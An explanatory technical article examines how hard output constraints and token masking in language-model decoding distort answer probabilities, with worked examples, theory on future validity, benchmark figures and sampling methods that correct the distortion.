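# Does forcing outputs to satisfy constraints make language models less truthful?

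## Hard output constraints and the kinds of truthfulness at stake

A language model produces text one small piece at a time. Developers often force its output to obey a rule when another program has to read it, because a stray word or a missing bracket can make that program fail. A hard output constraint is a rule that every output must satisfy, such as a grammar, a data format, a pattern or a closed list of permitted answers. Software enforces the constraint during generation by blocking every piece of text that would break it.

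Hard constraints guarantee the form of an output, but researchers disagree about how they affect its content. Some report that constrained models get more questions wrong, some that they do as well or better, and others that a rigid form leads models to make up information they don't have. The findings differ partly because researchers measure different things and partly because they change several things at once.

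### From next-token probabilities to whole outputs

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a bracket or a couple of digits. Given a prompt and any text after it, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. Separate software, called the decoder, picks a token, appends it and runs the model again, until it picks a special token that marks the end.

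The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it. For an output y of n tokens after a prompt x:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 thus make an output with probability 0.36.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, while sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. Because greedy decoding looks only one token ahead, it does not always reach the most probable whole output. Suppose "Yes" has probability 0.6 as a first token and "No" has 0.4, but the best continuation after "Yes" has probability 0.5 while one continuation after "No" has 0.9. Greedy decoding takes "Yes" and ends with an output of probability 0.30, although an output beginning with "No" has probability 0.36. Looking only one token ahead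 also causes problems when the decoder has to satisfy a constraint.

### What developers forbid

The simplest constraint is a closed list of answers, which programmers call an enum. A sentiment field, for example, might allow only "positive", "neutral" and "negative". A regular expression describes a pattern, such as four digits, a hyphen and two digits for a year and month. A grammar gives rules for building valid text out of parts, and can describe a whole programming language.

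In practice most developers write a JSON schema. JSON is a plain-text data format in which an object is a set of named fields between curly brackets. JSON Schema is a language for stating which fields must appear and what each may hold. It can fix the type of a field, the length of a list or the pattern of a string (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025, *JSONSchemaBench*). The same paper collects almost 10,000 schemas, most of them from real software, to compare the programs that enforce them.

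Those programs first convert the rule into a form they can check at every token. Outlines, a widely used open-source library, uses a finite-state machine and an index over the model's vocabulary, according to *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that the company instead converts each schema into a context-free grammar, because a finite-state machine cannot in general track brackets nested to any depth.

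A constraint's effect on truthfulness depends less on its notation than on which outputs it rules out. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) call a rule a format constraint if it fixes only the structure and allows any string in the answer field. A validity constraint also rules out some answers. For problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, their validity constraint allowed only those numbers. A reasoning constraint shapes the working before the answer, for example by forcing it to open with "Let's think step by step". A pure format constraint still lets the model express any claim somewhere in its output, but if a constraint limits answers to a list that omits the true one, no decoder can produce the true answer.

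### Token masking, one step at a time

The usual method of enforcement is token masking, which papers also call locally constrained or grammar-constrained decoding. At each step the software works out which tokens may legally follow the text so far and sets the probability of all the others to zero. The probability that remains on the allowed tokens is the valid mass, written Z_t for step t. The software then divides by it, so that the surviving probabilities again add up to one:

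masked probability = original probability ÷ Z_t for an allowed token, and 0 for any other

The decoder picks from what is left, greedily or by sampling, and the loop repeats.

OpenAI's announcement illustrates this with a schema for an object whose only field, "value", must hold a number. Suppose a developer supplies the minutes of a meeting, asks how many people attended, and enforces that schema. The generation might then run as follows.

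| Text so far | Tokens that may follow | Tokens the mask removes, for example |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` or `{"` | `Twelve`, `The`, `I` |
| `{"` | `value`, or a first part of it such as `val` | `count`, `attendees` |
| `{"value` | `"` or `":` | `s`, `}` |
| `{"value":` | a space, a minus sign, digits | `null`, `unknown`, a quotation mark |
| `{"value": 12` | more digits, a decimal point, `}` | `people`, a comma |
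| `{"value": 12}` | the end marker | any further comment |

Most of these steps leave the decoder little freedom. When only one token is legal, the decoder emits it whatever probability the model gave it. The step that determines the content is the number. Suppose the unmasked model gives 0.60 to `12`, 0.12 to `14`, 0.20 to `null` and 0.08 to a quotation mark that would open a sentence. The mask allows only the two numbers, whose probabilities sum to 0.72, so after rescaling `12` has probability 0.83 and `14` has 0.17. A greedy decoder returns 12. A sampling decoder returns 14 about one time in six, compared with about one time in eight without the mask.

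The procedure doesn't compare the number with the minutes. The schema would accept 9,000 attendees, or minus three. A developer could exclude negative numbers by requiring a whole number of at least zero, which turns a format constraint into a mild validity constraint, but 14 would still pass. OpenAI noted at launch that a model can still make mistakes inside the values. In *Structured outputs*, the guide for its Gemini models, Google likewise tells developers to validate values and prepare for outputs that fit the schema but are wrong.

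Hard constraints do not always guarantee even the form of an output. *Structured outputs*, Anthropic's guide for its Claude models, lists three exceptions: a safety refusal overrides the schema, a response that reaches its length limit may stop partway through an object, and a value from a closed list may come back with different capitalization.

### Use in 2026

All three of these companies now offer enforced schemas as a standard feature. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, covers the company's latest models from GPT-4o onward and uses GPT-6 Astra in its examples. It recommends using the feature instead of the older JSON mode whenever possible, because JSON mode ensures valid JSON but no particular schema. Anthropic later announced a public beta in *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) in November 2025, and the feature became generally available in February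 2026. Anthropic's current guide lists 17 models and covers access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as the company's own platform.

These documents show that the feature is available, but not how many requests use it. Google lists data extraction, classification and preparing inputs for other software tools among its uses. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* describes one customer, Alkimi AI, that passes data between pipeline stages through an enforced schema so that nobody needs to read the intermediate results. OpenAI and Anthropic also apply schemas to function calls, the messages through which a model operates other programs. A false value in such a message can lead to an action before anyone sees it. In early 2025, Geng and colleagues already called constrained decoding the dominant technology for enforcing structured output.

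### Asking for a format and enforcing it

A developer can get JSON from a model in two ways, and most products combine them. The first is a format request, an instruction in the prompt to reply in JSON with certain fields. It changes the text the model conditions on, and so changes every probability the model computes. The second is enforcement with the mask, which changes the probabilities at each step after the model has computed them, although each token it lets through becomes part of the text for the next step.

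Models often produce the requested format without enforcement. When OpenAI launched its feature, a model trained to follow complicated schemas matched them 93% of the time on the company's own test, and adding the mask raised that to 100%. The mask works badly, however, if the prompt doesn't also ask for the format. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide warns that in JSON mode, a model with no instruction to write JSON may emit whitespace until it reaches its length limit. The mask allows this because whitespace is legal there. The interface therefore returns an error unless the word "JSON" appears somewhere in the conversation.

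This bundling makes a simple on/off comparison hard to interpret. When a developer turns on structured outputs for Claude, Anthropic automatically adds a system prompt that explains the expected format, so comparing answers with the feature on and off cannot show whether the prompt or the decoder changed the score. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separates the two effects by testing models on a plain question, the same question with a format request, and the same request with the mask switched on. The difference between the first two conditions measures the effect of asking for a format, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of the decoder. The study leaves out the remaining combination, a mask with no format information in the prompt, because it produced incoherent text.

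### What it means for an output to be true

An output is truthful if its statements about the world are true. It is faithful to its source if it states only what the supplied text supports. If 14 people attended a meeting but the minutes mistakenly record 12, the true answer is 14 but the faithful answer is 12. A summarizer or data-extraction tool should normally be faithful, since its user wants to know what the document contains. Enforcing JSON output can make faithfulness harder to check. For example, Anthropic's citation feature, which links statements to passages in a supplied document, cannot be used with its JSON outputs.

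Honesty about ignorance concerns questions that the evidence does not settle. A model abstains when it declines to answer or reports that the evidence is insufficient. It fabricates when it gives a concrete value that the evidence does not support. A schema can allow abstention with an escape value, such as `null` or "insufficient_evidence".

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often its answers are right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. The confidence may be a number the model writes down or one software computes from token probabilities, and masking directly rescales the computed number. A model that is wrong 40% of the time can still be perfectly calibrated if it reports 60% confidence.

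*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) describes a case in which an output passes one of these tests and fails another. The input was a customer-support ticket that listed a high priority and three earlier contacts, but where the customer's words should have been, a note said that nobody had transcribed the call. The schema required a value for the customer's sentiment from a closed list. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 filled the field in all 20 trials, with values such as "frustrated". That output is valid JSON. If the ticket had been real, the output might well have been true, since people who call a fourth time are often frustrated. It is still unfaithful and a fabrication, because the ticket holds no record of what the customer said or felt.

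Most experiments on constraints measure accuracy, the share of benchmark questions on which the answer matches a reference, rather than measuring truthfulness directly. The result depends on how the researchers treat badly formatted answers. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if their parser cannot extract it, which favours enforcement. Lee and colleagues try the parser first and then search the raw text for the answer. On one mathematics test, they also had another model judge whether the answers were equivalent, which shrank the loss they had measured. Benchmarks of structured output have long scored the form of answers and ignored their content, but *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores both the accuracy of the values and compliance with the schema.

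### Three ways a constraint could do harm

Masking may change the relative probabilities of valid answers. An ideal procedure would take the model's distribution over whole outputs, discard the invalid ones and rescale once, which gives the exact conditional distribution. Masking instead rescales at every step, without regard to where each allowed token leads. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) points out that the distribution shifts substantially wherever the valid probability mass is far below one. A true answer can therefore become less likely relative to a false one, even though both satisfy the constraint.

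The format may also change how the model reaches its answer. When asked a question in plain prose, a model may write out several steps before answering. If it must return an object with a single number in it, it may have nowhere to write those steps, or may squeeze them into a text field. This can happen without a mask, and Lee and colleagues trace most of the accuracy loss in the openly released models they tested to the request for the format. Anthropic's grammar covers only the final response, so a Claude model with thinking enabled can reason freely before the constraint applies.

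A schema may also leave no room for the honest answer. Suppose the minutes in the earlier example do not mention attendance, and the model gives `null` a probability of 0.90, `12` a probability of 0.06 and `20` a probability of 0.04. If the schema admits only numbers, the mask removes `null`, and the probability of `12` rises to 0.60. Better sampling cannot fix this, because the exact conditional distribution also contains only numbers. More room to reason does not help either if the model concludes that the minutes don't give the attendance but the field still requires a number. The developer has to change the schema. OpenAI's guide warns that a model may hallucinate when the input is unrelated to the schema. It requires every field to be present and suggests allowing `null` as a second type where a value is optional. Anthropic also allows this, but limits each request to 16 fields with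 more than one type.

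## How masking tokens one at a time changes the probability of an answer

Masking rescales the model's probabilities at every step, while exact conditioning rescales them once, over complete outputs. This difference can change which of two permitted answers the decoder is more likely to return.

### Rescaling at every step or once

Take a valid output y of n tokens, the last of which is the end marker. At each step t, masking divides the probability of the chosen token by the valid mass Z_t. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of the whole output:

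masked probability of y = P(y) ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

The valid masses in this product depend on which tokens came before. For example, Z₂ is the share of probability on allowed tokens after the first token of y, so an output with a different first token usually has a different Z₂.

For the exact conditional distribution, let Z_C be the total probability of all valid outputs. This is also the chance that the model, running without a mask, would happen to produce a valid output. Then:

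exact probability of y = P(y) ÷ Z_C

The single rescaling divides every valid output's probability by the same number, so their relative probabilities don't change. If the model makes one valid answer three times as likely as another, it remains three times as likely after rescaling. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that no other distribution over the valid outputs preserves these ratios. Researchers call the step-by-step procedure local normalization and the single rescaling global normalization.

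Dividing the first formula by the second shows how far masking departs from exact conditioning for a given output:

masked probability ÷ exact probability = Z_C ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Masking produces an output too often when the product of its valid masses is smaller than Z_C, and too rarely when the product is larger. It therefore over-produces outputs whose generation included steps where the mask removed most of the model's probability.

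A low valid mass causes no distortion, however, if every valid output shares it. Suppose a model would normally open with "Sure" and gives an opening bracket a probability of 0.02. If every valid output starts with that bracket, the factor 0.02 appears in every product and also in Z_C, so it cancels out. Kempton and Burrell (2025) found something similar for samplers that cut off improbable tokens at each step. According to *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (2026), they concluded that the distortion depends on how much the product of retained masses varies between sequences, not on its average.

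Deployed systems use the local method. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that, to their knowledge, the open-source programs Outlines and XGrammar and OpenAI's interface all mask locally.

### A list with two names

Suppose a developer asks a model who chaired a meeting and allows only two answers, "John Small" and "Mary Jones". The model gives "John" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "Mary" 0.4. After "John", it gives "Small" only 0.01, because nearly all the probability goes to "Smith", which is not allowed. After "Mary", it gives "Jones" 0.9. To simplify the arithmetic, assume the output always ends after the surname.

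Both first names are legal, so the mask changes nothing at the first step and Z₁ is 1. At the second step, the valid mass is 0.01 after "John" and 0.9 after "Mary". The two valid outputs have probabilities of 0.006 and 0.36, so Z_C is 0.366.

| Output | Probability without a mask | Product of valid masses | Probability with masking | Exact conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Small | 0.006 | 0.01 | 60% | 1.6% |
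| Mary Jones | 0.36 | 0.90 | 40% | 98.4% |

Masking makes "John Small" about 37 times as likely as it would be under exact conditioning. Once the decoder has chosen "John", it cannot go back and change the first name. The mask then removes "Smith", so "Small" is the only allowed continuation, whatever probability the model gave it. Greedy decoding is worse because it returns "John Small" every time. "John" has the higher probability at the first step, even though the full name "Mary Jones" is 60 times as probable as "John Small".

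The same thing happens with real models. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) describes a code model completing a call that computes the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library. The model gave a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer offers, 19.21% to the correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which performs a different calculation. Because `matrix_power` exists, the mask allowed the decoder to start with `matrix`, the most probable first token at 60.46%. After `matrix_`, the model put 99.59% of its probability on `rank`, but the mask removed that token, so the decoder had to finish with another function. The probability of `matrix_power` rose to 57.70%, while that of the correct call stayed near 20%. The mask therefore changed the correct call from about 96 times as likely as `matrix_power` to about a third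 as likely.

### Why the distortion can help or harm

Masking favoured a wrong answer in the PyTorch case, but it could equally favour a right one. Suppose the true answer is "John Small", and the model has learned the chair's first name but has the surname wrong. Masking returns "John Small" 60% of the time, greedy masking always returns it, and exact conditioning returns it 1.6% of the time. Under exact conditioning, the list in effect counts as evidence against "John" because it lacks nearly everything the model expected after "John", and this inference is only as reliable as the model's probabilities.

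In an experiment by Vieira and colleagues, local normalization fit real text worse than exact conditioning on one collection and mostly better on another. The constraint allowed only the standard way of splitting a text into tokens. They tested six models from the GPT-2 and Llama families and measured log-loss, the number of bits needed to encode a real text with the model, which is lower when the model gives that text a higher probability. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences, exact conditioning had lower log-loss for all six models. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, local normalization had lower log-loss for five of the six. For the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, exact conditioning scored 160.1 bits and local normalization 161.5 on the Penn Treebank, compared with 246.8 and 245.8 on WikiText. These differences are under 1% because the models rarely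 put much probability on non-standard splits. Log-loss doesn't measure truth, but the WikiText result shows that departing from the exact distribution can bring a model closer to the data.

The formula also limits the harm that masking can do. For the same prompt, sampling with a mask never makes a valid output less likely than sampling without one, because the formula divides by valid masses, which are never greater than 1. In the example, masking raises the probability of "Mary Jones" from 36% to 40%, though exact conditioning would raise it to 98.4%. The extra probability comes from "John Smith" and other invalid outputs. With greedy decoding, if the unmasked output is already valid, masking leaves it unchanged because the mask never removes a chosen token.

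Masking therefore cannot make a correct, valid answer less likely than it is in an unmasked run of the same prompt, but it can make one less likely than it would be under exact conditioning. Masking can also turn a correct answer in the wrong format into a false answer in the right format, which lowers accuracy if a person or a lenient parser would have accepted the original.

### The missing factor is future validity

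Exact conditioning can also work token by token, but it needs information that the mask does not use. Future validity is the probability that the unconstrained model, continuing from a given prefix, would end with a valid output. Write Φ(v) for the future validity of the current text extended by token v, and p(v) for the model's ordinary probability of that token. By Bayes' rule, the exact probability of v as the next token is

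p(v) × Φ(v) ÷ the sum of p(u) × Φ(u) over all allowed tokens u

In the two-name example, Φ is 0.01 for "John" and 0.9 for "Mary". The exact rule gives "John" a probability of 0.6 × 0.01 ÷ 0.366, or 1.6%, at the first step, so it accounts for the missing "Smith" before the decoder chooses a first name. Masking uses the same rule with Φ set to 1 for every allowed token.

Mathematicians call this kind of reweighting a Doob h-transform. It conditions a random process on a later event by multiplying each step's probability by the chance that the event will still happen. Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that this transform describes exact conditioning on a grammar. They call future validity the survival probability.

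*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this quantity to the literature on grammar constraints as "expected future grammaticality". It showed that masking omits this factor and so does not preserve the model's distribution over grammatical outputs. Later papers start from this finding. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), which Park co-wrote, restates it and gives the exact next-token rule in the same form.

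*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts an example from the 2024 paper in which the model gives the same probability to each of the 32 possible strings of five binary digits. The rule allows `00000` and every string that starts with `1`, which makes 17 valid strings. Exact conditioning gives each of them a probability of 1/17. With masking, the first digit is equally likely to be `0` or `1`, and a `0` must be followed by four more zeros, so `00000` comes out half the time. This high probability comes entirely from the shape of the rule.

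Future validity can also fall long before the mask removes anything. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) consider a rule that no word may exceed five characters. A decoder can follow this rule and still reach "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg", where the word has to end but the model puts almost no probability on ending it. Lipkin and colleagues treat very low valid mass as a sign that generation has reached such a dead end.

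A length limit creates another kind of dead end. As Dang and colleagues note, a decoder writing JSON may keep opening brackets, each of which is legal because closing brackets could still follow. If the output reaches its length limit before the brackets are closed, it is invalid. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that endless repetition also occurs under JSON schemas, more often with smaller models, and attributes it to the same distortion.

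### When masking is exact

At a given step, masking matches exact conditioning if and only if every allowed token has the same future validity, meaning the same chance of leading to a valid output. Alpay and Senturk prove this, as do Nie, Meng and colleagues in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026). Equal chances cancel when the probabilities are rescaled, so masking is exact at that step even if every allowed token has only a 10% chance of leading to a valid output.

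Some common constraints nearly meet this condition. If the answers are the single tokens `A`, `B` and `C`, and the model is about equally likely to close the output properly after each, masking barely changes their relative probabilities. Masking is more likely to distort the relative probabilities of longer answers, especially when a valid answer starts the same way as a likely invalid one, as "John Small" does with "John Smith".

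The order of the parts of an answer also affects how much masking differs from exact conditioning. Suppose the list named the same people but put surnames first, and the model still gave the two people overall probabilities of 0.006 and 0.36, with almost nothing for anyone else called Small or Jones. The mask would remove "Smith" at the first step, and the decoder would choose between "Small" and "Jones" in the ratio of 0.006 to 0.36. This is nearly the same result as exact conditioning would give.

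When the condition fails, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of the gap. The KL divergence from the exact to the masked distribution is the average of the logarithm of their ratio, taken over tokens drawn from the exact one. For each allowed token, exact probability divided by masked probability equals Φ(v) ÷ Φ̄, where Φ̄ is the average future validity of the allowed tokens, weighted by their masked probabilities. This gives the identity that Nie and colleagues derive:

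KL divergence = average of log(Φ(v) ÷ Φ̄), over tokens v drawn from the exact distribution

In the two-name example, Φ̄ is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.366, and the divergence at the first step is about 0.83 with natural logarithms. The divergence would be zero if both first names had the same future validity.

Alpay and Senturk bound the gap using only the highest and lowest future validity among the allowed tokens. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If Γ is the highest future validity divided by the lowest, the total variation at one step is at most the square root of ½ log Γ. When the best token is at most 10% more likely than the worst to lead to a valid output, the total variation is at most 0.22. For the two names,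 Γ is 90 and the bound is above 1, which total variation can never exceed, so the bound is uninformative. The actual total variation is 0.58, the difference between 60% and 1.6%.

Software could avoid the distortion by computing future validity at every step, but this requires summing over all possible continuations. Nie and colleagues prove that the exact calculation is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, even when the model's token probabilities don't depend on the preceding text. This means it is at least as hard as a broad class of counting problems with no known efficient solution. Practical corrections therefore use estimates or handle only simple rules.

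### How large the gap is in practice

Nie and colleagues measured the total variation between the masked and exact distributions for Qwen3-8B, an openly released model with 8 billion parameters, and for much smaller artificial models. They chose rules simple enough for an exact calculation.

| Constraint | Model | Number of valid outputs | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced brackets | Qwen3-8B | 988 | 0.996 |
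| Balanced brackets | Toy model | 988 | 0.418 |
| JSON with a status field | Qwen3-8B | 3 | 0.188 |
| JSON with a type and a value | Qwen3-8B | 4 | 0.421 |
| JSON with an action and a target | Qwen3-8B | 18 | 0.174 |
| JSON with a method and a path | Qwen3-8B | 24 | 0.681 |
| JSON with a flag and a code | Qwen3-8B | 2,000 | 0.244 |

Both bracket figures come from the same rule, which allows strings of up to 16 brackets nested at most three deep. The 0.996 figure comes from 5,000 samples from Qwen3-8B. It is so high because the model had only about a one in ten million chance of writing a balanced string of this kind without a mask. In a later run with a prompt that asked for brackets, the gap was even closer to 1, and the exact distribution put almost all of its probability on stopping immediately, which gives an empty string. The example confirms the theory, but it also shows that a distribution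 can be faithful to the model and still be useless to someone who asked for brackets.

The figure of 0.418 comes from a toy language model that Nie and colleagues used to compare several methods with little computation. The model tends to open brackets, but shallow strings are more likely to end up valid. Masking did not account for this difference in validity and produced strings that averaged 5.85 brackets long, compared with 2.77 under the exact distribution. Across ten random versions of the toy model, the average gap was 0.319.

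The JSON results are more relevant to ordinary software. Nie and colleagues computed Qwen3-8B's probabilities at every point in every valid string, so the results contain no sampling error. In the status schema, "error" had a probability of 27% under masking, compared with 8% under the exact distribution. In the type-and-value schema, masking raised the probability of one type from 1.7% to 43.8%. In the method-and-path schema, masking changed the most likely output from a request for `metrics` (55.4% under the exact distribution) to a request for `api` (62.6% under masking). The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. Across three prompt wordings for each of four schemas, the gap between the two distributions averaged 0.405 and never fell below 0.119.

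A program reading the status field would see "error" more than three times as often as the model's own distribution implies. The study did not compare the outputs with true answers, so it does not show which frequency is closer to the truth. The schemas tested had only short, fixed values. Nie and colleagues made no exact measurement for schemas with free text, which have too many valid strings to list.

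Simple rules can also produce large gaps. Nie and colleagues tested a model that wrote a one with probability 0.7 at every position, and allowed only strings of 30 binary digits with at most 15 ones. Masking left the model's probabilities unchanged until a string had 15 ones, then forced zeros for the rest. At the first position, masking therefore kept the probability of a one at 0.70, while exact conditioning on the limit lowered it to 0.48. The total variation distance between the two distributions over whole strings was 0.909.

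Drawing more samples does not reduce the gap. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write test files for the database program SQLite. Only 2 of 500 outputs followed the required grammar without a mask. Masking made every output follow it, but the measured divergence from the exact distribution did not fall as the number of samples grew.

Speculative decoding doesn't remove the gap either. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which saves time without changing the large model's distribution. When the software also applies a mask, speculative decoding preserves the masked distribution instead. Nie and colleagues confirmed this in 33 combinations of model and rule. The outputs differed from the masked distribution by at most 0.007 in total variation.

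### When tokens do not line up with the rule

The formulas above treat an output as one sequence of tokens, but developers write rules about characters, and many token sequences can produce the same characters. Vieira and colleagues found hundreds of ways to split the short text "Hello, world" into tokens. Before training, a program called a tokenizer splits each text in one fixed way, the canonical split. The other splits don't appear in the training data, but the model still gives them small probabilities.

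A tokenizer mismatch occurs when the constraint software blocks the tokenizer's standard way of splitting a valid text and leaves only unusual ones. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) describes a case in Outlines, which at the time did not let a single token cross the boundary between two grammar elements, such as a name and a bracket. This ruled out tokens such as `r(4`, which joins the end of a function's name to a bracket and a digit. A function call that normally contains this token was still legal as text, but the decoder could write it only in smaller pieces, to which the model assigned lower probability. A different call could then score highest. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) reports that such mismatches can significantly lower accuracy and proposes a method that lets tokens cross these boundaries.

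Exact conditioning on the software's token rule would not solve this problem. If the rule forbids the canonical way of splitting an answer into tokens, Z_C also leaves out most of that answer's probability. The software has to accept every split that spells a valid text, or at least the canonical one.

Even when the constraint allows the canonical split, greedy decoding may not choose it. *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026) gives an example in which the decoder had to write four spaces and later the word "house". It chose a one-space token by a small margin and then continued in small pieces, using four tokens for the spaces and splitting "house" into `h`, `ous` and `e`. The whole output used about 40% more tokens. Software with slightly different rounding chose the canonical split from the start. Both versions spell valid text, but the split can affect the values that follow because the model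 conditions on tokens, not just characters.

An unfinished token can mislead the model in a similar way. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) gives the example of "processing", which normally has its own token. If the text so far is the usual tokens for "processin", its probability excludes the cases in which the model would have written "processing" as a single token. The model then assigns the missing "g" a low probability, although it would be obvious to a person. The paper studies prompts that end partway through a token, but software that inserts fixed text and then lets the model continue can create the same situation. Spaces can also cause problems. Many vocabularies contain one token for a word with a space before it and another for the word alone, and *Lost in Space* (2025) notes that the model may represent the two quite differently even though they look the same to a reader.

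In *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, Xu and Bouyarmane (2026) built a mask for closed lists that accepts any token whose characters stay within at least one listed value, so the canonical split of each value remains available. They note that a developer could add a rule enforcing canonical splits without changing the mask itself.

Models also tolerate some unusual token splits. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025) gave models text split in ways that never occur in training. Stronger models generally handled these splits better, though performance fell as the splits moved further from the canonical form. Models trained to follow instructions continued to write fluently, while those without that training responded as if the odd splits were misspellings and sometimes produced nonsense.

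## Sampling methods that correct the distortion

Researchers have proposed several ways to sample from the exact conditional distribution, or close to it, instead of the masked one. Some are exact from the first output, some only approach exactness as they use more computation, and some are faster but leave some error. Even an exact method samples valid answers in proportion to the model's own probabilities, so it cannot help if the model favours a false answer.

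### Drawing whole outputs and discarding failures

Rejection sampling runs the model without a mask, checks the finished output and starts again if it breaks the rule. The outputs that pass follow the exact conditional distribution, because discarding invalid outputs doesn't change how often one valid output appears relative to another. In the example where only "John Small" and "Mary Jones" are allowed, 1,000 runs would produce "Mary Jones" about 360 times and "John Small" about 6 times, and would fail about 634 times.

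On average, the software needs 1 ÷ Z_C runs for each valid output, where Z_C is the total probability of all valid outputs. That is 2.7 runs for the two names, but about 250 for the SQLite test files, where only 2 of 500 unmasked outputs were valid.

Long outputs make the problem worse. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) point out in *Approximately Aligned Decoding* that if each token has a probability p of breaking the rule, an output of d tokens obeys it with probability (1 − p)^d. At an error rate of 1% per token, a 500-token output succeeds about once in 150 attempts.

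Rejection is practical when the model usually follows the rule anyway. In *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to turn questions into SQL database queries. Plain rejection needed about two runs per valid query.

### Remembering what failed

Plain rejection sampling wastes work because it can draw the same invalid output again. Adaptive rejection sampling records each failure and removes its probability from later draws. CARS, a method from Parys and colleagues, removes more probability at a time. After every draw, it uses the grammar to find all the tokens that were illegal at each position in the output and rules them out. In one small example, this removed about seven times as much probability as recording only the failure.

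CARS stores the forbidden beginnings in a trie, a tree in which texts with the same beginning share a branch. For each prefix u, it tracks R(u), the probability that a continuation of u avoids everything ruled out so far. It then draws the next token v with probability

p(v) × R(uv) ÷ R(u)

This is the exact next-token rule with R in place of future validity. R starts at 1 and falls as the software finds more invalid continuations, but it never drops below the true future validity.

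Suppose the first draw in the two-name example is "John Smith". CARS rejects it and rules out every surname except "Small" after "John", which lowers R for "John" to 0.01. The next draw starts with "John" 1.5% of the time, and the chance that a draw is valid rises from 37% to 90%. Once a draw has started with "Mary", CARS rules out the wrong surnames after "Mary" too, and every later draw is valid.

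Sampling is exact from the start, even while the trie of known failures is incomplete. Removing those failures divides the probability of every valid output by the same number, and the software still rejects any new failure. The software can therefore stop updating the trie at any point and keep sampling exactly. Parys and colleagues also prove that the acceptance rate never falls and that later draws remove less probability on average than earlier ones.

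In a test that asked for XML documents, CARS needed 440 draws to produce 100 valid outputs, while plain rejection and ordinary adaptive rejection both failed to produce that many within 2,000. CARS saves fewer draws for a developer who needs one output per prompt, because the trie stores probabilities for a single prompt and the first draw is no more likely to be valid than an ordinary unmasked one.

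CARS also performs poorly when errors have little in common. If a rule requires a particular token at position 20, each failure eliminates only one of the many ways to write the first 19 tokens. In one SQLite test, no exact method produced 100 valid files within 2,000 draws with either of two Qwen models.

ASAp (Adaptive Sampling with Approximate expected futures) is an older method from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024). It also records invalid continuations, but keeps the mask on and never rejects an output. Its first output is therefore an ordinary masked sample, and its probabilities can become less accurate before they improve. If the first output is "Mary Jones", ASAp lowers its estimate of future validity for "Mary" to 0.9 but leaves the estimate for "John" at 1. The probability of starting with "John" then rises from 60% to 62.5%, although the exact figure is 1.6%. CARS would draw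 "John" just as often at that point, but would reject 99% of those draws at the surname.

ASAp converges to the exact distribution, but this can take thousands of samples. On the SQLite test files, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 samples from ASAp were further from the exact distribution than samples from plain masking. Melcer and colleagues use the name ASAp for a version that draws without a mask and restarts after each failure. That version is adaptive rejection sampling, so it is exact, and its results do not apply to the masked version.

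### Going back only part of the way

Restarting after every error takes a lot of computation when an output is long. Approximately Aligned Decoding can keep part of the failed output instead. When it reaches an invalid token, it removes the failed text from the distribution and rechecks that text's tokens from the beginning. If a token's probability has risen, it keeps the token. Otherwise, it keeps the token with a probability equal to the new probability divided by the old one. At the first token it rejects, it draws a replacement and continues from there. This is the acceptance test from speculative decoding, with the old distribution as the draft model and the updated one as the large model.

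After "John Smith" fails, the probability of "John" falls from 60% to 1.5%. The software therefore keeps "John" only about 2.5% of the time and otherwise switches to "Mary". Over all possible runs, "John Small" comes out about 2% of the time, close to the exact 1.6%.

The result is not exact because the software runs this test only after an error, when it would also need to run it on some outputs that never reach an error. Melcer and colleagues measured the remaining distortion with an artificial model that writes three letters, each equally likely to be A, B or C. The table gives the KL divergence between 10,000 samples and the exact distribution, with the number of model evaluations per output token in brackets.

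| Valid strings | Masking | Approximately Aligned Decoding | Restarting after each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| `AAC` and every string starting with `B` or `C` | 0.384 (1.11) | 0.154 (1.21) | 0.001 (1.23) |
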